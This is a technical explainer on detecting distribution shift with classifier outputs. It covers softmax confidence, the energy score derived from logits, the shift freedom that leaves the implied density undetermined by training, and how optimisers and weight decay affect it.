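# Using the density implied by a classifier's logits to detect distribution shift

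## Classifiers, distribution shift and the idea of monitoring input density

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or paragraphs of text, into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and then run it on new inputs, assuming that these come from the same source as the examples. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or when an object appears on the road that was not in the training photographs. The classifier still assigns these inputs to one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify such inputs as they arrive, so that the system can refer them to a person or switch to a safer procedure. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017, but the problem is much older. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,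 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomalies back to 1969.

One proposal is to use the classifier to detect distribution shift. Its raw outputs can also serve as an estimate of how common an input is among the training data, and if that estimate were accurate, detecting shift this way would take almost no extra computation.

### What a classifier computes

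A hypothetical camera system in a car classifies whatever is in front of it as a pedestrian, car or truck. Its developers trained it only on daytime pictures, none of which shows a bicycle.

For each picture x the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, written fₖ(x) for class k. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

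P(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

If the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for car and 1 for truck, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy loss used in training is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a pedestrian and 3.17 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, explains that softmax and cross-entropy are used together because the outputs then approximate posterior probabilities, meaning the chance of each class given the input.

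The probability density p(x) describes the inputs without their labels. A colour image 32 pixels on a side consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and the training images form a cloud of such points. The density is high where the cloud is thick and close to zero where the space is empty. A value of p(x) is a density rather than a probability, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) note in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*; integrating the density over a region gives a probability. Text is discrete, so a text model can give each string an actual probability, which is used in the same way.

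Research in this field often uses three image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN contains images of the same size showing house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. In a common experiment, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10 and then feed it SVHN images to test whether a detector can distinguish them from CIFAR-10 images.

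### What can shift

Distribution shift means that the inputs and labels a classifier meets in use follow a different joint distribution from the training data. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. For example, pictures from a car's camera are darker at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that the network never learned, such as a bicycle if the training data had no bicycle class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes much the same distinction. It treats the two shifts as separate axes and recommends a detector for each, one to flag the bicycle as an unknown concept and one to warn that performance may drop after dark.

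The two kinds of shift call for different responses. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a bicycle, so Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction. At night the correct label is still available and the network may well find it, so researchers more often use covariate shift to test how well a model generalises. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that even two covariate shifts can call for different interventions.

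Existing detectors do not keep semantic and covariate shift separate. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods meant for semantic shift rely heavily on covariate shift, and so tend to reject familiar classes whose appearance has changed. In the same paper, a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected covariate-shifted images almost perfectly. Both kinds of shift alter p(x), because new classes bring new inputs, so a density-based monitor cannot use a low density to determine which has happened.

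*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists concept shift, in which the labelling changes but the input density p(x) stays the same. This would happen if a regulator decided that pickups now count as trucks. A monitor that looks only at the inputs cannot detect it. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar road sign. A Chinese sign is outside the domain a European car was designed for, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear too few times in the training set for the network to learn it.

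Flagging one odd input is also different from detecting a change in a stream of inputs. A single bicycle among ten thousand frames will barely move any average, so only a frame-by-frame test can catch it. If dirt builds up on the lens, each frame may pass that test while the hourly average drifts. Pooling frames also makes weak evidence useful. If a test that normally flags 5% of ordinary frames has flagged 9% of the last ten thousand, something has very probably changed. Most of the research concerns single inputs, and Yang and colleagues limit their survey to them.

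### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detection score is a single number that a program computes for an input and compares with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. Density can serve as a detection score, and so can the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest of the class probabilities (0.844 in the example above). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later methods to improve on in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

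Suppose that a higher score means a more familiar input. Twenty ordinary daytime frames score 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30. Five frames with bicycles score 4.5, 8.5, 10.5, 13.5 and 20.5. A threshold of 12 accepts nineteen of the twenty ordinary frames, or 95%. It also lets through the bicycles at 13.5 and 20.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and here it is two out of five, or 40%. (The letters stand for "false positive rate"; "positive" here means "accepted as normal", which confuses nearly everyone at first.)

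AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. In the example, 20 ordinary frames and 5 bicycle frames make 100 pairs. All 20 ordinary frames score higher than each of the three lowest-scoring bicycle frames, 17 score higher than the bicycle frame at 13.5, and 10 score higher than the one at 20.5. The ordinary frame therefore scores higher in 60 + 17 + 10 = 87 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

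An AUROC of 0.87 sounds much better than missing two bicycles in five, but both figures describe the same scores. Neither figure depends on how rare bicycles are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, which is the usual situation for an alarm on a working system.

### Why a confident answer settles little

A simpler alternative to monitoring input density is to distrust the classifier when the probability it reports is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this idea on images, text and speech, and some of their results appear below. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, notMNIST a set of letters in printed typefaces, and SUN a collection of photographs of scenes.

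| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean top probability on the unfamiliar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| MNIST | random Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.75 | 65% |
| Wall Street Journal text | weblog text | 0.61 | 93% |

The baseline has lasted because its ranking is often decent, but the probabilities themselves can be misleading. A digit classifier given pure static assigns an average probability of 91% to its top digit. Detection works there only because real digits get even higher probabilities, and the margin can be small. It nearly disappears on the weblogs, which are close in style to newspaper prose.

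Part of the reason is that the softmax gives the classes probabilities that must sum to 1, and "none of these" is not one of the classes. Given a bicycle, the road classifier must still divide all the probability among pedestrian, car and truck.

Bayes' theorem shows that a better classifier would not cure this. The posterior probability of a class is

P(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / p(x), where p(x) = Σⱼ p(x | j) P(j)

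In Bayes' rule, p(x | k) is the density of inputs within class k, and P(k) is how common the class is. If an input were a million times rarer under every class, the numerator and denominator would both shrink by that factor, and P(k | x) would stay the same. The probabilities therefore describe how the classes compare at x, without measuring the overall density of inputs there.

Even a perfect classifier can be most confident where it has no training data. A one-dimensional example shows this, and Bishop's 1995 report works out the general form. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. The exact posterior for the right-hand class is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 1, the centre of that class, the posterior is 0.88. At x = 10, it is within about two parts in a billion of 1, although the density there is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so low that no training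 example would be expected.

Bishop's report does recommend a threshold on the largest posterior probability, but for inputs where classes overlap. There the largest posterior is low and errors are common, so a hospital might reasonably pass such doubtful images to a human expert. The threshold helps with a blurred shape that could be a pedestrian or a car, but it does not protect against the bicycle.

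*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) describes an early case of this failure outside image recognition, in fault monitoring on a 34-metre spacecraft-tracking antenna at Goldstone, California. A small neural network classified sensor readings as normal operation or one of three known faults. During one trial, large transients of unknown origin appeared in the sensor data. The network alone detected that conditions were not normal, but it labelled the disturbance as one of the three known faults. A second version, which combined the network with a model of the input density and added a fifth state for "unknown", classified the same readings as unknown. Smyth also tried the density model alone, which detected unknown states about as well as the combined version but was much worse at telling the known states apart.

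### Bishop's proposal

A year later, Christopher Bishop made the general case in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). The paper addresses a practical problem: industrial users could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of error. It relates the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output, gives a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrates the procedure by monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

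Nalisnick and colleagues restate the idea in modern terms. A density model is trained alongside the classifier on the same inputs, but without the labels. If a new input's density under this model is below some threshold, the system makes no prediction, because the classifier was probably trained on too few examples in that region to draw a dependable boundary there.

That reasoning rests on a checkable premise that a network's predictions get less certain as the density of its training data falls. Bishop had conjectured such a relationship, and Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) examined it in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* for models that predict a number rather than a class. The part of the error bar that comes from uncertainty about the model's weights shrinks sharply from its starting value near a data point, and where data are plentiful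 its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the density. But this proportionality holds at best in dense regions, where ordinary noise in the data contributes far more to the error bar anyway, and it breaks down in the sparse regions that an alarm is meant to detect. There is therefore decent support for the loose claim that predictions far from the data deserve less trust, but much less for reading a density value as a measure of how wrong the network is likely to be.

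This approach was difficult in practice because it needed a second model to estimate input density. Smyth observed that density models typically scale poorly with the number of input dimensions, and so used only two of the twelve available features in the antenna's density model. Even a 32×32 colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Deep generative models can now fit densities to images of that size, but this requires training and running another large network. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that several kinds of these models assign higher likelihood to SVHN digits than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on.

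One can interpret the sum of a classifier's exponentiated logits as an unnormalised density, meaning a density up to an unknown constant factor. The network already computes the logits in order to classify, so using this sum for Bishop's check would require no second model. Hodge and colleagues call a detector built into the model a filter, and a separate algorithm around the model a wrapper. Filters are efficient, but their performance is tightly coupled to that of the model. In the example of the bicycle at dusk, the alarm would depend on the same three logits that produced the wrong label.

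## The density implied by a classifier's logits, and why training leaves it open

Classifiers normally use their logits only to compute the class probabilities p(k | x). *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the same logits to define a joint distribution over inputs and classes, without changing the network. The algebra is valid, but standard training rewards only correct predictions, and infinitely many densities over the inputs are compatible with the same predictions.

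### From logits to a density

Grathwohl and colleagues begin by defining a joint density over an input x and a class k:

p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(fₖ(x)) over all classes, integrated over all possible inputs. Dividing by Z makes the joint density total 1. Z is the same for every x in a given network.

Summing over the classes removes the label and leaves a density over inputs alone:

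p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

The numerator is the implied density. It is also the denominator of the softmax. Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives the class probabilities:

p(k | x) = p(x, k) / p(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

This is the ordinary softmax, because Z cancels. The joint density therefore agrees with every prediction the classifier makes.

It is easier to work with logarithms. The log of the implied density is the log-sum-exp of the logits, and the energy score is minus that number:

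E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

The term "energy" comes from physics, where a system is usually found in its low-energy states. Here, low energy means that an input is common, and high energy means that it is unfamiliar.

Suppose the road classifier gives a picture logits of 5 for pedestrian, 1 for car and 0 for truck. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the log-sum-exp is about 5.02 and the energy is about −5.02. For the picture from the previous section, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials add up to 64.7. The unknown Z is the same for both pictures, so under this reading the first is about 2.4 times as common as the second (152.1 / 64.7).

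Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that they had found a generative model "hidden within every standard discriminative model". This is true in the sense that one can always write the formula down. But the derivation starts from a definition and shows only that it is consistent with the softmax. It does not show that the definition is the only consistent one, or that the resulting p(x) resembles the distribution of the training data.

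### Earlier versions of the idea

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) traces the reading of logits as unnormalised log-densities to Bridle (1990). The energy vocabulary became standard later. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes a broad family of models that assign a single number, the energy, to each configuration of some variables. An image paired with a label is one such configuration, and the negative of that label's logit can serve as its energy.

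Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this to modern image classifiers, with an ingredient that Grathwohl and colleagues later left out. They wrote the density of images within class k as

p(x | k) = exp(fₖ(x)) q(x) / Zₖ

where q(x) is a reference distribution common to all the classes, such as random static. The logit then describes how the class differs from static, and the reference supplies the rest of the density. Dai and colleagues used this formula to draw synthetic images, of starfish for example, from AlexNet, an image classifier trained in the ordinary way. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, developed the same construction and worked out what the density looks like inside the network.

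Grathwohl and colleagues use the special case in which q(x) is constant, so the density depends only on the logits. This simplifies the formula, and computing the score takes almost no work beyond the classifier's forward pass. But it also removes the only part of the earlier density that was deliberately chosen to describe inputs.

### The shift freedom

Take any function g(x) that assigns one number to each input, and add that number to every logit. The new class probabilities are

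exp(fₖ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(g(x)) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))] = p(k | x)

The factor exp(g(x)) appears above and below the line and cancels, so every prediction stays the same. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so the loss stays the same too. The implied density has nothing to cancel the factor against:

Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

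The shift freedom is the freedom to add the same function g(x) to every logit without changing the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret state it for an arbitrary g and point out that it makes individual logits "meaningless on their own".

Adding 10 to each logit in the example turns (5, 1, 0) into (15, 11, 10). The probabilities are still about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, but the log-sum-exp goes from 5.02 to 15.02, so the picture's unnormalized density grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Adding 10 for every picture would leave the normalized density unchanged, because Z would grow by the same factor. But the added amount, g, can differ from picture to picture. If a network added 10 only for pictures taken at dusk, it would classify every picture as before, but its energy score would make the dusk pictures look very familiar.

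Shifting a classifier's logits can make them imply any positive density q(x) over inputs without changing its predictions. Adding g(x) = log q(x) − log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) to every logit makes the sum of the exponentiated logits equal q(x) exactly. Setting g(x) to minus twice the log-sum-exp instead flips the sign of the energy score for every input. This would turn a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 into one with an AUROC of 0.13, while leaving the classifier's accuracy and loss unchanged.

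*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) altered the logits of VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, without changing its final outputs. The alteration added to every logit ten times the summed activity in the upper left corner of the network's last pooling layer. The paper studied heatmaps, which are meant to show the parts of a picture that drive a prediction. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits highlighted the upper left corner whether the picture showed a soccer ball or a maze. The same alteration multiplies the implied density by the exponential of the added term, so a picture that produces high activity in that corner would look extremely familiar.

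Lerma and Lucas also showed that further training would not repair the network. The loss does not depend on the added term, so its gradient with respect to that term is zero. If they had trained the altered network from scratch with the same initial weights, it would have ended up with the same trained weights as the original. More data does not help either, since even an unlimited supply of labelled pictures would determine only p(k | x). The log of the joint density is log p(x) + log p(k | x), and cross-entropy trains only the second term. (Adding a training objective for the first is possible, at a cost that a later section takes up.)

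Dai and colleagues had noticed the same freedom in 2014, in terms of the reference distribution q(x). Replacing q(x) with another distribution q₁(x) and subtracting log(q₁(x) / q(x)) from every logit leaves the density of each class unchanged. Shifting every logit by the same function of x is therefore equivalent to changing the reference distribution. A classifier learns how its classes differ from each other, but training does not determine what they have in common.

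A convention such as subtracting one class's logit from all of them, so that this class always has a logit of zero, does not settle the implied density, because the result depends on which class is chosen. In the example, the log-sum-exp is 5.02 if truck is the zero class, 4.02 if it is car, and 0.02 if it is pedestrian, and these differences vary from one picture to the next. The convention would be meaningful under the assumption Xie and colleagues make, that one category, the base category, consists of samples from the known distribution q(x). Each remaining logit then measures a class relative to a known distribution, which settles the density. The road classifier was not trained with a class of pure static that could serve as the base category.

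### What settles the logits in practice

The logits of a trained network have a particular common shift. The loss does not determine it, so it must come from the initial weights, the architecture or the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). In a common design, we can work out much of what determines the shift.

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the picture into a vector of features h(x), and the last layer computes a logit fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ for each class k, where wₖ is a weight vector and bₖ a constant. Adding g(x) to every logit adds g(x) to their mean, so the mean logit is a convenient measure of this shift in the logits. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use the fact that, apart from any constants bₖ, the mean logit is the dot product of the average weight vector and h(x).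 If the weight vectors add up to zero, the mean logit is the same for every input, familiar or not.

For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to wₖ is

(pₖ − yₖ) h(x)

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the yₖ, so the gradients for the different classes sum to zero. In the example, if the picture does show a pedestrian, the multipliers of h(x) are −0.02444, 0.01787 and 0.00657.

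Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, moves each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient on a random batch of examples. Each step therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors at its random initial value. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as one case of a general rule that symmetries of the loss produce conserved quantities during training, much as they do in physics. The symmetry here is the shift freedom.

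Most training also includes L2 regularisation, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which adds λwₖ to the gradient for class k. When training has settled at a stationary point, every gradient is zero. Summing the gradients over the classes cancels the cross-entropy part and leaves λ Σₖ wₖ = 0, so the weight vectors sum to zero whatever the data or the earlier layers. If the penalty does not cover the constants bₖ, their sum stays at its initial value, but this shifts every input's energy equally and does not affect the ranking.

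Kunin and colleagues also calculated that the sum decays as exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. When they trained VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG19, on a reduced version of ImageNet, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, plain SGD takes 20,000 steps to shrink the sum by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

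Research on neural collapse supports the same conclusion. In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the class averages and weight vectors line up in a symmetric arrangement. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that full collapse requires the weight vectors to sum to zero. A fully collapsed network therefore has a constant mean logit, again up to the constants bₖ.

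### Where the zero sum fails

The argument holds only if the optimiser treats all the classes' gradients alike. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so the classes' steps no longer cancel. How the regularisation is applied also matters. Adam with L2 regularisation adds the penalty to the gradient before rescaling it, which Zhao and colleagues call coupled weight decay. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly in a separate step.

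Zhao and colleagues compared these methods in over 3,900 training runs. One set of runs trained a small image network to recognise clothing. Here is how far from zero the summed weights ended in those runs, using a measure based on the squared length of the sum.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Final value | Change during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | down more than 99.5% |
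| SGD | decoupled | 0.55 | down 69% |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | down 81% |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | more than doubled |

The measure fell toward zero in both SGD runs, as theory requires, but one run ended before reaching it. The measure rose under AdamW and under a method that uses only the sign of each momentum-averaged gradient. With decoupled decay, the sign-based method finished at 3,186. For a simplified version of AdamW and a simplified network, Zhao and colleagues proved that the measure rises to a positive limit proportional to (K − 2)², where K is the number of classes.

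That limit is zero for two classes. Their gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so Adam rescales them equally and the steps again cancel. AdamW's separate weight decay then shrinks the sum of the initial weights toward zero.

Zhao and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of weight decay while keeping their total strength fixed. As they moved from decoupled to coupled decay, the summed weights shrank smoothly and the validation accuracy hardly changed. Two teams could therefore train equally accurate classifiers on the same data and get energy scores that contain quite different information, because one used Adam (coupled decay) and the other used AdamW (decoupled decay).

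Language models show the drift on a larger scale. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or word fragments), often around 50,000 of them. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) proved that SGD, with or without momentum, keeps the average output weight vector fixed. They also proved that Adam generally moves it, because Adam scales up the gradients for rare tokens more than those for common ones. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the average vector was 0.82 times as long as a typical individual vector. When they applied the same rescaling to every token's gradients, the ratio was 0.03 and the model's test loss was slightly lower.

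Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) make the connection to the shift freedom explicit in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They show that in exact arithmetic and without weight decay, a drift in the mean logit changes neither the predictions nor the gradients. But computers round numbers, and large logits leave fewer digits for the differences that determine the probabilities. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg repeat an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first class should get a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if rounding turns 128.5 into 128. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, the logits grew under AdamW at every level of precision, but training stayed stable in 32-bit arithmetic and broke down only at reduced precision.

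Some developers of language models do constrain the shift, for numerical stability. A common method, the z-loss, adds a small multiple of the squared log-sum-exp to the training loss. (The "z" stands for the sum over tokens for one input, not the partition function Z.) This penalises the log of the implied density for differing from zero. It removes the freedom on the training data, but it does so by pushing all training examples, common or rare, towards the same density. The penalty is never applied to unfamiliar inputs, because they don't appear in training. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg also note that the z-loss does not force the mean logit to zero.

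### What the energy score contains when the mean logit is zero

The log-sum-exp splits into a part that the shift freedom controls and a part that the class probabilities control. Write L(x) for the log-sum-exp. By the definition of the softmax, log pₖ = fₖ(x) − L(x). Averaging this over the K classes and rearranging gives

L(x) = mean logit − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The last term is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, to the softmax output p is

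KL(u‖p) = Σₖ (1/K) log((1/K) / pₖ) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

and therefore

L(x) = mean logit + log K + KL(u‖p)

If the mean logit is zero, the log-sum-exp equals log K plus the divergence, so it depends only on the class probabilities. If the mean logit is any other value that is constant across inputs, the ranking of inputs by log-sum-exp still depends only on the class probabilities.

As a check, subtracting the mean of 2 from the logits (5, 1, 0) gives (3, −1, −2), with the same probabilities. The exponentials are 20.086, 0.368 and 0.135, and the log of their sum is 3.025. Adding log 3 (1.099) and the divergence (1.926) also gives 3.025.

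This undercuts much of the appeal of the energy score for networks trained with SGD and L2 regularisation. The score was appealing because it keeps the one number per input that the softmax discards, the shift common to all the logits, which might contain evidence about p(x). In these networks, training drives that shift towards a constant, and what remains in the score is a summary of how much the logits differ between classes. The previous section used Bayes' theorem to show that these differences do not measure how common an input is.

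With two classes and logits whose mean is zero, the energy score and the maximum softmax probability rank inputs in the same order. The logits are a and −a for some number a, so the log-sum-exp is log(exp(a) + exp(−a)) and the maximum softmax probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|a|)). Both depend only on |a| and increase with it, so the two scores have the same AUROC and FPR95 on every dataset.

With three or more classes the rankings can differ, because the energy score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the road classifier gives pedestrian a probability of 0.9 for two pictures. In the first it gives car and truck 0.05 each, and in the second it gives car 0.099 and truck 0.001. If the mean logit is zero for both, the log-sum-exp is 2.03 for the first picture and 3.11 for the second. The implied density is therefore about 2.9 times as high for the second picture,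 only because the remaining probability is split less evenly. This difference comes from the class probabilities, and only experiments can show whether it is a useful clue to familiarity.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with two normally distributed classes centred at −1 and +1, shows how badly the result can miss the true density. Apart from constants, the true log-densities of the two classes are

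−(x + 1)²/2 = −x²/2 − x − 1/2 and −(x − 1)²/2 = −x²/2 + x − 1/2

To classify perfectly, a network needs only the parts that differ, −x and x, which are exactly its logits if their mean is zero. The shared term −x²/2 makes the density fall away from the data, but it is a function g(x) of the kind that the softmax cancels. Without it, the implied density is exp(x) + exp(−x), which is lowest midway between the classes and rises without limit on both sides. At x = 10, the implied density is about 7,000 times higher than at x = 1, the centre of the right-hand class, whereas the true density is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times lower.

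Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that the gradients of a network's logits with respect to the pixels tend to pick out recognisable parts of the image, when the shift freedom would allow them to look like anything. They conjectured that ordinary training might accidentally bring the implied density close to the true one. But the zero-mean result can explain the structure in the gradients without assuming that the network has learned a density. If the mean logit is constant, each logit equals log pₖ minus the average of all the log-probabilities, plus that constant, so its gradient depends only on the class probabilities. The conjecture could still be partly right, since the true density and the class probabilities may change in similar places.

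When the mean logit is not constant, as one would expect after training with AdamW on more than two classes, the energy score contains a quantity that the probabilities lack, the average weight vector multiplied by the features. Cross-entropy does not train the network to make this quantity larger for familiar inputs, though it may happen to be, for instance if those inputs produce larger features.

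### Does a normalised density exist?

So far we have treated the partition function Z as an unknown constant, but it may be infinite. If it is, we cannot normalize by dividing by Z, so the logits do not define a probability density. This happens in the two-class example, where the area under exp(x) + exp(−x) is infinite.

Deep networks commonly behave the same way. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling up any input eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes linearly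 with the scale. Except in rare directions, and under a mild condition on the network, one logit rises faster than all the others, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

Their theorem concerns the softmax probability, but the same straight lines determine the implied density. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, so far from the data it follows the line with the largest slope. If that slope is positive, the density grows exponentially. With a constant mean logit, the slopes average zero, so at least one is positive unless they are all equal. The implied density then grows without limit in almost every direction, so Z is infinite, and inputs look more familiar by the energy score the further they are from the training data.

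A network whose mean logit varies could avoid this, but all its logits would have to fall in almost every direction, and the loss does not encourage that. Limiting the size of the logits does not help either, because the implied density then stays above a positive constant and its integral over an infinite space is still infinite. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, an older design based on distances to stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Their logits all tend to zero there, so the implied density levels off at K. This ranks inputs more sensibly than a density that grows exponentially, but the density still cannot be normalised.

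The reference distribution in the earlier work solved this problem. Multiplying by the density of Gaussian noise adds −‖x‖²/(2σ²) to the log-density, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and σ is the noise's standard deviation. This squared term eventually outweighs any linear growth, so the density falls off and Z is finite. Xie and colleagues warn that without the reference distribution, the density "is not even integrable". But the fall-off comes entirely from the chosen reference, not from the classifier.

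For images, Z is finite and the implied density is proper. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a box of finite size, and a ReLU network's logits are bounded within that box. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. Z is also finite for text with a maximum length, because the number of possible strings is finite. For sensor readings with no natural limits, Z may be infinite.

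Computing Z is infeasible in practice even when it is finite. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image could take only two values, there would still be about 10⁹²⁵ images to sum over. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that for most energy functions one cannot compute Z or even estimate it reliably. Ranking inputs does not require Z, since it is the same for all of them. But without Z, an energy of −5.02 does not correspond to any particular rarity, and the same value from another network may mean something else. Engineers who use the score therefore have to choose its threshold by measuring the energies of ordinary held-out inputs, and measure again whenever they retrain the network, even if its accuracy has not changed.

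## The energy score as a detector

A score that does not measure density could still separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score as a detector for classifiers that are already trained. It beat the maximum softmax probability on the standard tests of 2020, but later papers have compared it with other detectors on dozens of networks, and it does worse than the maximum softmax probability on most of the newer image classifiers in recent comparisons.

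### Computing the score and setting a threshold

The method does not change the classifier's weights. For each input x, the system computes the log-sum-exp of the logits, L(x), and flags the input if L(x) is at or below a threshold. Developers set the threshold so that most held-out ordinary inputs, usually 95%, score above it, which requires no unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose that 95% of the road classifier's held-out daytime frames have a log-sum-exp above 4.5, and the system flags any frame that scores below that. The frame with logits (5, 1, 0) scores 5.02 and passes. The frame with logits (4, 2, 1) scores 4.17, so the system flags it, even though the classifier gives pedestrian a probability of 0.84.

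Liu and colleagues also tried a temperature T, which turns the score into T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T). Raising T from 1 towards 1,000 made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart, so they recommend T = 1, which leaves nothing to tune. The worse separation is to be expected, because the score approaches T log K plus the mean logit as T grows, and cross-entropy training does not push the mean logit higher for familiar inputs.

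A single threshold ignores differences between classes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) plotted the largest logit for each predicted class, using the same CIFAR-10 network as Liu and colleagues. These logits were on different scales for different classes, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary images flagged a much larger share of some classes than of others. The false-alarm rate can therefore change when the mix of classes changes, even if no unfamiliar images arrive. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class.

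### How it differs from softmax confidence

Write f_max for the largest logit and p_max for the maximum softmax probability. For the top class, the softmax identity from the previous section reads

log p_max = f_max(x) − L(x)

Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue that softmax confidence is a biased score. Familiar inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger log-sum-exp, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same confidence to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and an SVHN house number (0.99), but their negative energies, L(x), were 11.19 and 7.11.

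A detector only compares scores with a threshold, so the wider gap between the energy scores is not an advantage in itself. A threshold between the two confidences would also separate this pair. The energy score helps only if, across many inputs, it ranks in-distribution inputs against shifted ones better than confidence does.

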